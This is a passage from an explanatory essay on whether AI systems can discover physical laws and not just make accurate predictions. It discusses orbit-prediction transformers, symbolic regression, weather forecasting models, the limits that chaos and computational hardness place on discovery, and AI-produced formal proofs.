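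| C | A principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None by July 2026 |

According to Shalyt and colleagues, physics began with pattern prediction. Mayan astronomers forecast events in the sky from repeating cycles, without equations. Kepler found equations that fitted the data, and Newton, Maxwell and Einstein found principles from which physicists could derive such equations. AI seems to have gone in the opposite direction. Early programs such as Bacon produced formulas, while the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, produce accurate predictions but no formulas. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because better predictions bring immediate benefits.

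The trend depends partly on which systems one counts, since automodel and AutoSR both appeared in 2026 and both return equations. The history also has exceptions, as Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge. Kepler believed he was explaining the planets' motion, and Maxwell reached his equations using imaginary vortices that physicists later dropped. Shalyt and colleagues judge a discovery by whether it compresses more phenomena into a simpler mathematical structure. Supporters of model-finding systems could accept that standard, since it is close to the one such a system would apply.

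General relativity is the harder challenge for supporters. Einstein started from principles, such as the idea that the laws of physics should take the same form for every observer, rather than from a curve fitted to Mercury's orbit. He looked for a theory that satisfied those principles and only then turned to the evidence. Shalyt and colleagues think that current AI can judge how well a hypothesis fits data and work out what a theory implies, but that it has not yet made discoveries this way.

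They think language models lack the judgement to pick, out of many bold ideas, the one that deserves years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make that choice, so a model has little to learn it from, and its training also favours answers that most experts would find plausible. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they report no experiment that tests it. They do not think creativity is missing, given that an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. They also expect that a system could search for principles by proposing temporary axioms, deriving their consequences with algebra software and discarding the axioms that fail.

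### Who chooses the variables

A search for the underlying law still needs quantities to work with. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of William Farr, who studied London's cholera outbreak of 1849 and found that deaths fell sharply with height above the Thames. He attributed this to foul air collecting in low places. A machine trained on his records could have predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak, but it could not have arrived at a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

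One new variable, the company that supplied a house's water, made a great difference. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow found that houses whose company drew water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames had more than eight times as many cholera deaths per house as those supplied by a rival company that drew its water upstream. Snow did not identify the microbe either, but his comparison showed which water to avoid.

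Gregor Mendel inferred discrete units of inheritance just from counting pea plants and their seeds, which weakens Djajadikerta's further argument that an AI trained on centuries of breeding records would never have discovered the gene. In one experiment Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. If each plant carries two hidden factors, one from each parent, and "round" dominates, the expected ratio is 3 to 1. The same model predicts that a third of the round seeds will grow into plants with only round offspring, and Mendel found that 193 out of 565 did. A program that could add hidden variables might find this model, because it shortens the description of the counts. But Mendel designed the crosses himself, and counting peas could not have revealed that genes consist of DNA.

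*A General Theory of Scientific Discovery for AI* (2026) proposes letting the machine choose its own variables. The system would start with raw observations and a record of the conditions under which it made them. It would introduce an object or a variable only if doing so reduced the description length. For example, a system observing the night sky would treat Jupiter as an object only if tracking it let the system encode future images in fewer bits. The paper presents a design but no experiments, and people would still supply the candidate programs and decide what the system should predict.

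### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits well also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass, and the planets between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of it. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token. The model had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

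The transformer predicted the orbits of new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from predicting that no planet moves.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further on a small data set) to output the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and used PySR to find a formula that matched the predicted forces. In the true law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar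 systems, and none was the true law.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. The second formula cannot vary by more than a factor of 1.9, although the true force on a planet falls by a factor of 19,600 between 0.3 AU and 42 AU, the range of orbit sizes in the simulation. To check that the method could work, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple nearest-neighbour program the true positions, velocities and masses. PySR then recovered the correct law from that program's predictions in all five samples.

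They also ran a small test of three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining force values. The prompt did not identify the values as forces. Most answers were poor, but newer models have long since replaced all three.

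### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one physical quantity, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the kind of pattern a learning method prefers when the data allow several. A network that has learned how orbits work should generalise from a few examples in a way that depends only on the physical state, meaning the positions, velocities and masses. The probe has four steps.

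1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record its predictions for new inputs.
3. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, starting from the original network each time.
4. Check whether inputs with similar states received similar predictions and inputs with different states received different ones, and compare the result with that of a method that has direct access to the state.

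They also applied the probe to a much simpler world, in which a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line and can step right, step left or stay put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at the second position. Suppose the fine-tuning examples give each position a random label, 0 or 1. A network that generalises by position will give both sequences the same label, while one that relies on other features of the sequences will often give them different labels.

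The orbit transformer did badly on the probe, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Networks trained on the board game Othello also did badly, even though more than 99 percent of their predicted moves were legal. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Their training task, predicting the next move, rarely required them to tell such boards apart.

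The probe does not capture all useful knowledge, however. On Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet training on moves had clearly taught the network something about the board, because when both learned a new task, deciding which player had more pieces, the trained network was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent.

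### How a transformer came to represent forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the transformer received its data. They made three changes.

1. *Continuous coordinates.* Dividing space into bins hides the fact that neighbouring bins are close together, because the transformer starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin. In the original network, the best linear map from these lists to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. Liu's group fed in the coordinates directly.
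2. *Noisy training contexts.* With continuous coordinates, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into its star or flies away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to recover from its own errors. It then predicted more accurately than the version with bins.
3. *A short attention window.* The researchers limited the number of past positions the transformer could use, in the extreme case to two.

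They then looked for weighted sums of the network's internal activity that matched either the force on the planet or the parameters of its elliptical orbit. The length of the window determined which of the two they found.

| Positions in the window | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network that predicts a planet's next position from only the last two has to calculate the effect of the star's pull in some form. For example, a planet might move on a circular orbit of radius 1, with an acceleration of 1 towards its star. If its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time, the last two positions could be (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). With nothing pulling on it, the planet would go next to (1.020, 0.199). It actually goes to (0.980, 0.199), so it has shifted 0.040 towards the star. This shift is the acceleration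 multiplied by the square of the time step.

With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. If the star's location is known, only the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation are unknown, and 100 positions determine these well even when each one is noisy. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, predictions were more accurate with longer windows.

That last result supports the sceptics. A system that chose its window by prediction error alone would have chosen the long one and arrived at Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the current and previous ones. They also knew to look for forces. They acknowledge that the network does not produce an explicit law.

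Their task was also simpler than the original one. Each simulation had a single planet, and the star's gravity was the same in all of them. If the stars had different masses, two positions would not be enough, because a planet that has passed through the same two points curves more sharply around a heavier star. The network would need at least a third position to work out the strength of the star's gravity.

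### Whether the test erased the knowledge

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, suspect that the earlier result came from how the model was measured rather than how it was trained. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer's parameters unchanged and trained only a linear readout, a weighted sum of its internal activity, to predict the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Symbolic regression on the readout gave a formula close to Newton's law, with a 1/r² term plus some leftover terms.

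Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal signals for speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, because every star in the fine-tuning set they reconstructed had the same mass. This criticism applies to the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It applies less well to the larger test, where the stars varied in mass, judging by Vafa and colleagues' description.

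Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, where the networks predicted badly, the linear readout's estimates of the energy were off by about 140 percent. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent, because the network learned the new task during the test.

The two groups measured different things. The readout shows that the transformer's internal activity contained information about the force, but the probe shows that the transformer did not rely on it when learning something new. The readout must be trained on true force values, so a scientist who had never heard of force could not have trained it. The information is therefore of limited use for automated discovery until a further step, such as an unsupervised search for simple relationships inside the network, can extract it.

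Agents can also succeed without an accurate world model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three leading methods on simple tasks such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. They had each learned model predict its own internal state many steps ahead, then compared these predictions with the states it computed from the actual observations. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards even though the predictions failed within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of one agent that had learned rewards and actions directly, so it had to plan with its world model alone. The image-trained version's reward dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. In a version trained on exact physical states, reward was almost uncorrelated with model accuracy across 30 tasks.

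### Whether the orbits revealed the masses

The force laws may also have been strange because the orbits did not contain enough information. Vafa and colleagues left out the pulls between planets, so only the star's gravity affected each planet's motion. Each planet's acceleration was GM/r², where M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The planet's own mass, m, does not affect its acceleration. A planet ten times heavier is subject to ten times the force but is also ten times harder to accelerate, so it follows the same orbit.

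However, the correct answer in the force test was GMm/r². The planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000, so the forces on two planets with identical orbits could differ by the same factor. No one could have worked out the forces from such orbits alone.

This explains some of the nonsense in the formulas, but not the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. This removed the planet's mass, so the transformer only had to learn how the force changes with distance. In the larger test, they supplied two true force values for each test orbit. Multiplying one of these by the square of the distance gives GMm, the only constant needed to calculate the force in the rest of that orbit.

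Vafa and colleagues also reran the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, each moving around their common centre. A learner could work out both masses, because the bodies' distances from the centre give the ratio of the masses and the period gives the sum. PySR still found a wrong law, m₁/e^r. But if the orbits were as large as in the main experiment, more than half were too slow for any sequence to show a complete one. Neither body had more than a hundredth of the Sun's mass, so an orbit 20 AU in size would take at least 630 years, and a sequence of 1,000 observations half a year apart covers 500 years at most.

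Real astronomical data reveal the masses because real bodies pull on one another. Jupiter's moon Io orbits at a distance *a* of 0.00282 AU with a period *P* of 0.00484 years. In these units, *a*³/*P*² is the mass of the central body as a multiple of the Sun's, which is about 0.00096 for Jupiter. The same calculation gives a star's mass from the orbit of one of its planets.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their neural network had an adjustable number for each body and a component that calculated an interaction for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. Once the network had learned to predict the accelerations, PySR searched for a formula that matched the component's output and found Newton's law of gravitation. Refitting the adjustable numbers with this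 formula gave the bodies' masses almost exactly. The formula also predicted the motions more accurately than the network did.

This is the best evidence that a predictor can lead to a law, but the system had a lot of physics built into it. Its design included Newton's second law, that acceleration equals force divided by mass, and his third, that any two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces. The system found the law of gravitation after people had supplied the concepts of force and mass, which were a large part of Newton's achievement.

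### Whether broader data would favour Newton

For one planet and its star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same positions, so more data of this kind would never favour Newton. Data from a system with several planets would, because the planets pull one another slightly off their ellipses. At its closest, Jupiter pulls on Saturn about 0.5 percent as strongly as the Sun does, and the effects build up over the years.

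A system that prefers short descriptions would choose Newton's law over Kepler's laws once Newton's law shortens the description of the data by more than the extra bits needed to state it. Suppose, for illustration, that Newton's law takes 200 bits more to write down than Kepler's laws, and that the masses of eight planets take 20 bits each, for a total of 360 extra bits. If Newton's law then saves 3 bits per observation by accounting for the pulls between planets, it gives the shorter description after 120 observations. If the data show no such pulls, it saves nothing, and Kepler's laws remain the better choice however many observations there are. Data on moons and comets would increase Newton's advantage, because the same law covers them all.

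The orbit experiments therefore tested whether a learner would find Newton's law while withholding most of the evidence for preferring it. This is a good defence of model-finding systems that score descriptions by length, but a weaker one of ordinary neural networks, whose training lowers prediction error without directly penalising a patchwork of special rules. A large enough network could learn Jupiter's effects on Saturn as one more rule. Neither Vafa's group nor Liu's trained a transformer on planets that pull on one another, so their work doesn't show whether broader data alone would lead a transformer to the general law.

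### Hurricane forecasts without a stated theory

For many purposes, people need only the prediction. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext, a model whose forecasts can give an extra day of warning before a storm. In September, Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reported that WeatherNext had predicted that year's storm tracks more accurately than any other publicly available model. It had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

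In early October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida coast near Destin. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted the storm would move towards southeastern Louisiana, while WeatherNext predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. People in Destin could prepare for the storm without knowing why WeatherNext predicted it would go there.

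WeatherNext does not return an equation for the motion of the air, but its forecasts do not show that prediction makes theory unnecessary. Physicists have known the equations of fluid motion since the nineteenth century, and conventional models solve them approximately. Forecasting is difficult because the calculation is enormous and because chaos magnifies small errors in the starting conditions. AI weather models also usually learn from reconstructions of past weather that meteorologists produce using physical simulations, so the theory has already shaped the training data.

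Shalyt and colleagues accept that some fields may have no simple law. Physics has benefited from a separation of scales, which lets astronomers calculate Jupiter's orbit without knowing its weather. In much of chemistry and biology, small details affect large-scale behaviour, and accurate prediction may be the best possible result. A model-finding system that returned a large, unreadable model in such a field would not have failed. But it would have to distinguish such a field from one where a short law exists and the search has missed it.

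A model's lack of an underlying law matters most when conditions change. A weather model learns from the climate of recent decades, and its record in 2026 is weak evidence of how well it would forecast over an ocean several degrees warmer than any in its data. To be powerful as well as useful, a model-finding system has to predict accurately in such conditions.

### An experiment that could settle the question

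Longer observation is not always enough to identify the right model. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this for agents that plan with a learned world model. The model can match everything an agent has experienced and still be wrong about actions the agent has not tried. More episodes of the same kind will never reveal the error, but trying the other actions can. For one mathematically simple class of systems, *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions under which varied actions let a learner recover the true state and the rules by which it changes. If the learner has hardly varied one kind of action, its errors about that kind can be very large, and halving the variation can double the factor by which they grow.

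Shalyt and colleagues discuss two tests of whether AI can find new principles. Demis Hassabis proposed the first, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. This would be close to the real history, but later ideas could leak into the training data, and people would have to decide which observations to include. The second is to place a system in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Leaks are much less of a problem there because the laws can be ones nobody has written about.

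A decisive experiment could combine these artificial worlds with the lessons of the orbit studies.

1. Generate several hundred worlds with different laws. In one, the force might fall with distance to the power of 2.4 and depend on a property that no sensor records. Some worlds should have no short law at all.
2. Give the system raw images instead of coordinates, so that it has to find the objects and variables itself.
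3. Let one copy of the system watch isolated pairs of bodies, let another watch crowded groups, and let a third move the bodies around.
4. Run every copy both with and without a built-in preference for short laws that act locally in space and time.
5. Without any further training, ask each copy for predictions far outside its data, and for a law that a person can read and test.

The fifth step distinguishes a law from a good fit. If a force's true exponent were 2.4, a system that had settled on an inverse-square law because it matched the nearby data would overestimate the force by a factor of about 2.5 at ten times the distance. A few of the worlds could also have laws that are very clumsy to express in existing mathematics and short only in a new notation. Success in those worlds would come closest to a Category C discovery.

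If copies without the built-in preference found the laws once they could watch crowded groups or move the bodies, the sceptics would be wrong about what prediction can achieve. If only the copies with the preference found them, people would still be supplying a principle, as Liu and colleagues did when they shortened the window. The worlds without a short law would show how often a system reports one anyway. Scientists would need to know that rate before trusting a law the system finds in real data.

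## How far data, computation and experiments limit discovery

In an artificial world, researchers can generate as much data as a system needs, but real-world observations take time and money. The power of a general model-finding system therefore depends partly on how much it could infer from very few observations.

### Physics from three frames

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a great deal can be discovered from little data. In his story, people as gifted as Einstein are a thousand times more common than on our Earth. Stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Each change encodes one bit, and the sequence stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. The bits turn out to form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each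 cell.

Scientists spend years looking for rules that compress the grid. To guard against overfitting, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. Two theories remain, one in which the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and one in which it is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and only the first theory fits it. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, the fourth adds little, and the fifth is almost exactly what the scientists expect.

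Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. Three frames are the fewest that can reveal acceleration. He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that repeated or irrelevant bits add nothing. But he thinks human scientists are nowhere near these limits.

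Simple counting seems to support him. A 640-by-480-pixel webcam frame at 24 bits per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits, while some defenders of his claim estimate that a program for general relativity would need only a few thousand.

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that too many theories fit the same frames. The apple might fall because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, because the ground pulls equally on everything, or because of an unseen property like electric charge. A sharper camera would not rule out the spaceship, because gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small enough room, a principle on which Einstein built general relativity.

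Under Newton's law, apples also attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, it would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To arrive at Newton's law, the system would have to assume that an enormous object lies outside the picture. It also could not tell how gravity weakens with distance, because during a fall of one metre the Earth's pull increases by about 0.00003 percent under an inverse-square law and 0.00005 percent under an inverse-cube law.

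In the reply, the blogger included a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later revealed that both were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so a system that inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

Some of these objections don't apply to Yudkowsky's literal claim, which is only that the system would have general relativity under consideration. A system that lists enough short theories will eventually include the right one. But to act on that theory, the system also needs a reason to prefer it to the others, and the three frames do not provide one.

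*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, argues that a system may not have time to work out an answer even if the data imply it. A map of 200 cities contains everything needed to find the shortest route through them, but trying every route would take far longer than the age of the universe. A system also has to build each inference on earlier ones, and can skip steps only if its training or design has already given it the relevant knowledge.

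This is a good argument against a mind that starts with no knowledge and understands everything at once, but a weaker argument for limits on systems that have already learned a lot. Specialised programs have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out most routes without trying them.

### Why more data may not help

*N* bits have 2^*N* possible values, so they can distinguish at most 2^*N* hypotheses. For example, 20 bits can distinguish about a million. They reach this maximum only if each hypothesis predicts a different string of bits. If two hypotheses predict the same observations, no amount of data can distinguish them.

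Intermediate cases are more common. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased towards heads by a known amount, and is in fact biased. The table shows how many tosses it takes on average to gather 10 bits of evidence, which is enough to favour the right hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1.

| Chance of heads if biased | Evidence per toss (bits) | Tosses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.53 | 19 |
| 60 percent | 0.029 | 340 |
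| 51 percent | 0.00029 | 35,000 |
| 50 percent | 0 | No number is enough |

Each toss adds one bit of data in every row of the table, but how useful that bit is depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. Similarly, in titotal's example, a camera with 400 million pixels records almost nothing useful with its lens cap on. The 2,001st frame of a falling apple adds very little to the first 2,000.

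### Chaos

A discovery system that has found the right law may still be unable to forecast with it. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the growth time is the time in which an error becomes *e* (about 2.72) times larger, a starting error ε reaches one tenth after ln(0.1/ε) growth times. For a starting error of one in a million, this is ln(100,000), or about 11.5 growth times.

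| Starting error | Growth times until the error reaches one tenth |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 11.5 |
| One in a billion | 18.4 |
| One in a trillion | 25.3 |

Measuring the starting state of a chaotic system 1,000 times more accurately always extends the prediction by ln(1,000), or about 6.9, growth times, however expensive the improvement is. A growth time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The limit matters less for systems with long growth times. The growth time for the inner planets is about five million years, so chaos does not prevent accurate predictions of their positions over centuries.

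Errors grow much faster in pinball. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that the error in a ball's position grows about fivefold each time it bounces between three discs. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from setting up the ball much more precisely than an atom's width. The bounces follow simple geometry, so a better theory would not improve the prediction.

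Skilled pinball players still score well, because they catch the ball and aim it at ramps where its motion is predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues similarly that an AI system could outsmart people without being able to predict chaotic events. Chaos therefore limits forecasting much more than the ability to achieve goals.

Theoretical limits on prediction can also be too pessimistic. By one estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI weather models trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physical simulations on many measures. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. First, the estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, while a neural network learns a general rule for how weather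 changes. Second, the training data leave out small, fast movements of the air, where errors grow most quickly. The network learns the average effect of these movements on large weather systems without inheriting their errors.

They tested this with four versions of the Pangu-Weather model, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, but the 1-hour version only up to 2.0 days. The 1-hour version also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which could account for part of the drop. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulated system, where networks that learned from complete data forecast the large-scale behaviour about seven times worse. A system may therefore forecast better if it ignores some of the detail.

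Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the traditional limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts. They used the known weather of 2020 to calculate which starting conditions would have given the AI model GraphCast its best forecasts. These conditions reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent, and some skill remained after 30 days. The result shows that better starting conditions exist for this model, but the calculation used the weather being forecast, and nobody yet knows how to find such conditions in time for a real forecast.

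### Laws that are slow to apply

Some systems are hard to predict even when their starting conditions are known exactly. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to find out what the system will do is to work through its steps.

His best-known example is rule 30, a cellular automaton that produces rows of black and white cells, each row from the one before. The colour of a new cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. To find the middle cell of row one million by applying the rule, a computer has to update about half a trillion cells.

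In Rule 90, by contrast, a new cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. A short calculation with the binary digits of the row and column numbers gives the colour of any cell directly. Wolfram calls such shortcuts pockets of computational reducibility, and he thinks science has succeeded by concentrating on them. He thinks AI may find more of them but can never "solve science", because irreducible behaviour will always remain.

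Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network predicted the simple regions well and the complicated ones only roughly. One small network is weak evidence about AI in general. Wolfram's broader argument also depends on his unproven principle that most complex processes are equally sophisticated computations.

Irreducibility is also less of an obstacle to finding a law than to applying it. Rule 30 has only eight cases, one for each colouring of three neighbouring cells, and a system that sees enough complete rows can read off all eight. A program search could find the rule even from the middle column alone, by trying all 256 rules of this type. A method that looked only for statistical patterns would probably classify the column as noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure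 an observer with limited computation can learn from data, and it counts the output of pseudorandom generators as unpredictable for such an observer. So in practice, a system's irreducible error depends partly on its method and computing power.

### How hard it is to find the best formula

Computation also limits the search for a law. The time to search through all programs doubles with each extra bit of length, as the discussion of Levin search showed. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that any method for finding formulas could avoid such growth in every case.

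NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to decide whether numbers from a given list, each used as often as one likes, can add up to a given target. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can add up to 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not to 29. Virgolin and Pissis turn this puzzle into a formula search.

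1. Treat the numbers as the inputs of one observation: *x* = 6, *y* = 10, *z* = 15.
2. Treat the target as the output.
3. Allow addition as the only operation.

The formula *x* + *y* + *z* fits perfectly if the output is 31, but no formula does if it is 29. A fast method for finding the best formula would therefore solve every such puzzle, including those with hundreds of very long numbers.

This result concerns the worst case, and the cases in the proof are very unlike ordinary scientific problems. They have one observation and many inputs, and the only goal is the best fit, with no penalty for the formula's length. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by a different method, representing the whole space of formulas as a network.

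Real problems often have structure that makes them easier. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) calculates that there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the 40 symbols of the longest formula in the AI Feynman benchmark, even if the formula's layout is known. AI Feynman still recovered the benchmark's physics formulas by splitting them into smaller parts. The hardness proofs rule out a guarantee of quickly finding the best formula in every field, but a system could still succeed in most cases scientists care about.

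### What an intervention adds

Experiments can separate hypotheses that observation can't. Suppose two genes, X and Y, are each active in half of a population of cells. Y is active in 80 percent of the cells where X is active and in 20 percent of the cells where X is inactive. X might switch on Y, or Y might switch on X. Both models predict the same data and take the same number of bits to write down, so observing a million more cells would not favour either.

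A biologist could instead force X to be active in every cell. Y will then be active in 80 percent of them if X controls Y, but will stay at 50 percent if Y controls X. If X is the cause, about 36 cells provide 10 bits of evidence on average. Forcing Y as well would reveal whether a third gene controls both.

| Model | X and Y match when nobody intervenes | Y active when X is forced on | X active when Y is forced on |
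|---|---|---|---|
| X switches on Y | 80 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| Y switches on X | 80 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| A third gene controls both | 80 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Observation sometimes reveals causes without an experiment. For example, if two genes are uncorrelated with each other but both are correlated with a third, the third can't be the cause of both. John Snow's comparison of water companies worked because the circumstances happened to resemble an experiment, and a system that can only observe depends on finding such circumstances.

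Choosing experiments well also reduces the number needed. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 genes causes a disease in mice, and that a laboratory can switch off any group of genes at once. Testing the genes one at a time would take about 512 experiments on average. If each experiment switches off half of the remaining candidates, ten experiments are enough.

A well-designed experiment can require elaborate equipment. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish used lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. As titotal points out, nobody could have collected these data by accident.

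In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested whether AI can choose its own experiments. ARIA built five virtual worlds, each with about five invented laws, and gave a research agent called Albert three to six simulated instruments in each. One part of Albert proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose between them, and a third carried out the chosen experiment. Albert could repeat this for up to 24 hours.

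With Gemini 3.5 Flash as its language model, Albert found every relationship in the cause-and-effect world, but only two of the five laws in the chemistry world. With GPT-5.5, it found all five chemical laws and all but one of the causal relationships. It found at most three of the five laws in each of the ecology, genetics and physics worlds with either model. ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise false laws, so these figures overstate how far a scientist could trust a single run. They are still good evidence that language models can discover rules that are not in their training data, because the laws were deliberately different from those on Earth.

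### Fields where checking is cheap

The cost of an experiment matters most when a system has to test many ideas. In mathematics, a test can cost almost nothing. Once a proof is written in Lean, a formal language, a computer can check every step.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The theorem concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

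Written out in full, the determinant and the permanent of a table with 20 rows and columns each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Claude's proof shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the work required by any method that uses only addition and multiplication on ordinary numbers must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. This is another limit on discovery, and it applies to any system, however intelligent.

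*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI published a different proof, with 440,000 lines, less than four hours later. Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, so people still have to compare the two. For this they need to read only the theorem and its definitions, not every line of the proof.

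As with FunSearch, an expensive search is worthwhile when its result is easy to check. An example is OpenAI's proof in September that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the Lean version is public, so others can check it without repeating the search. According to the article, the search cost millions of dollars and used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent working for a century.

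A proof can show only what follows from the equations. Physicists still need measurements to find out how closely those equations describe real water or air.

### Fields where checking is expensive

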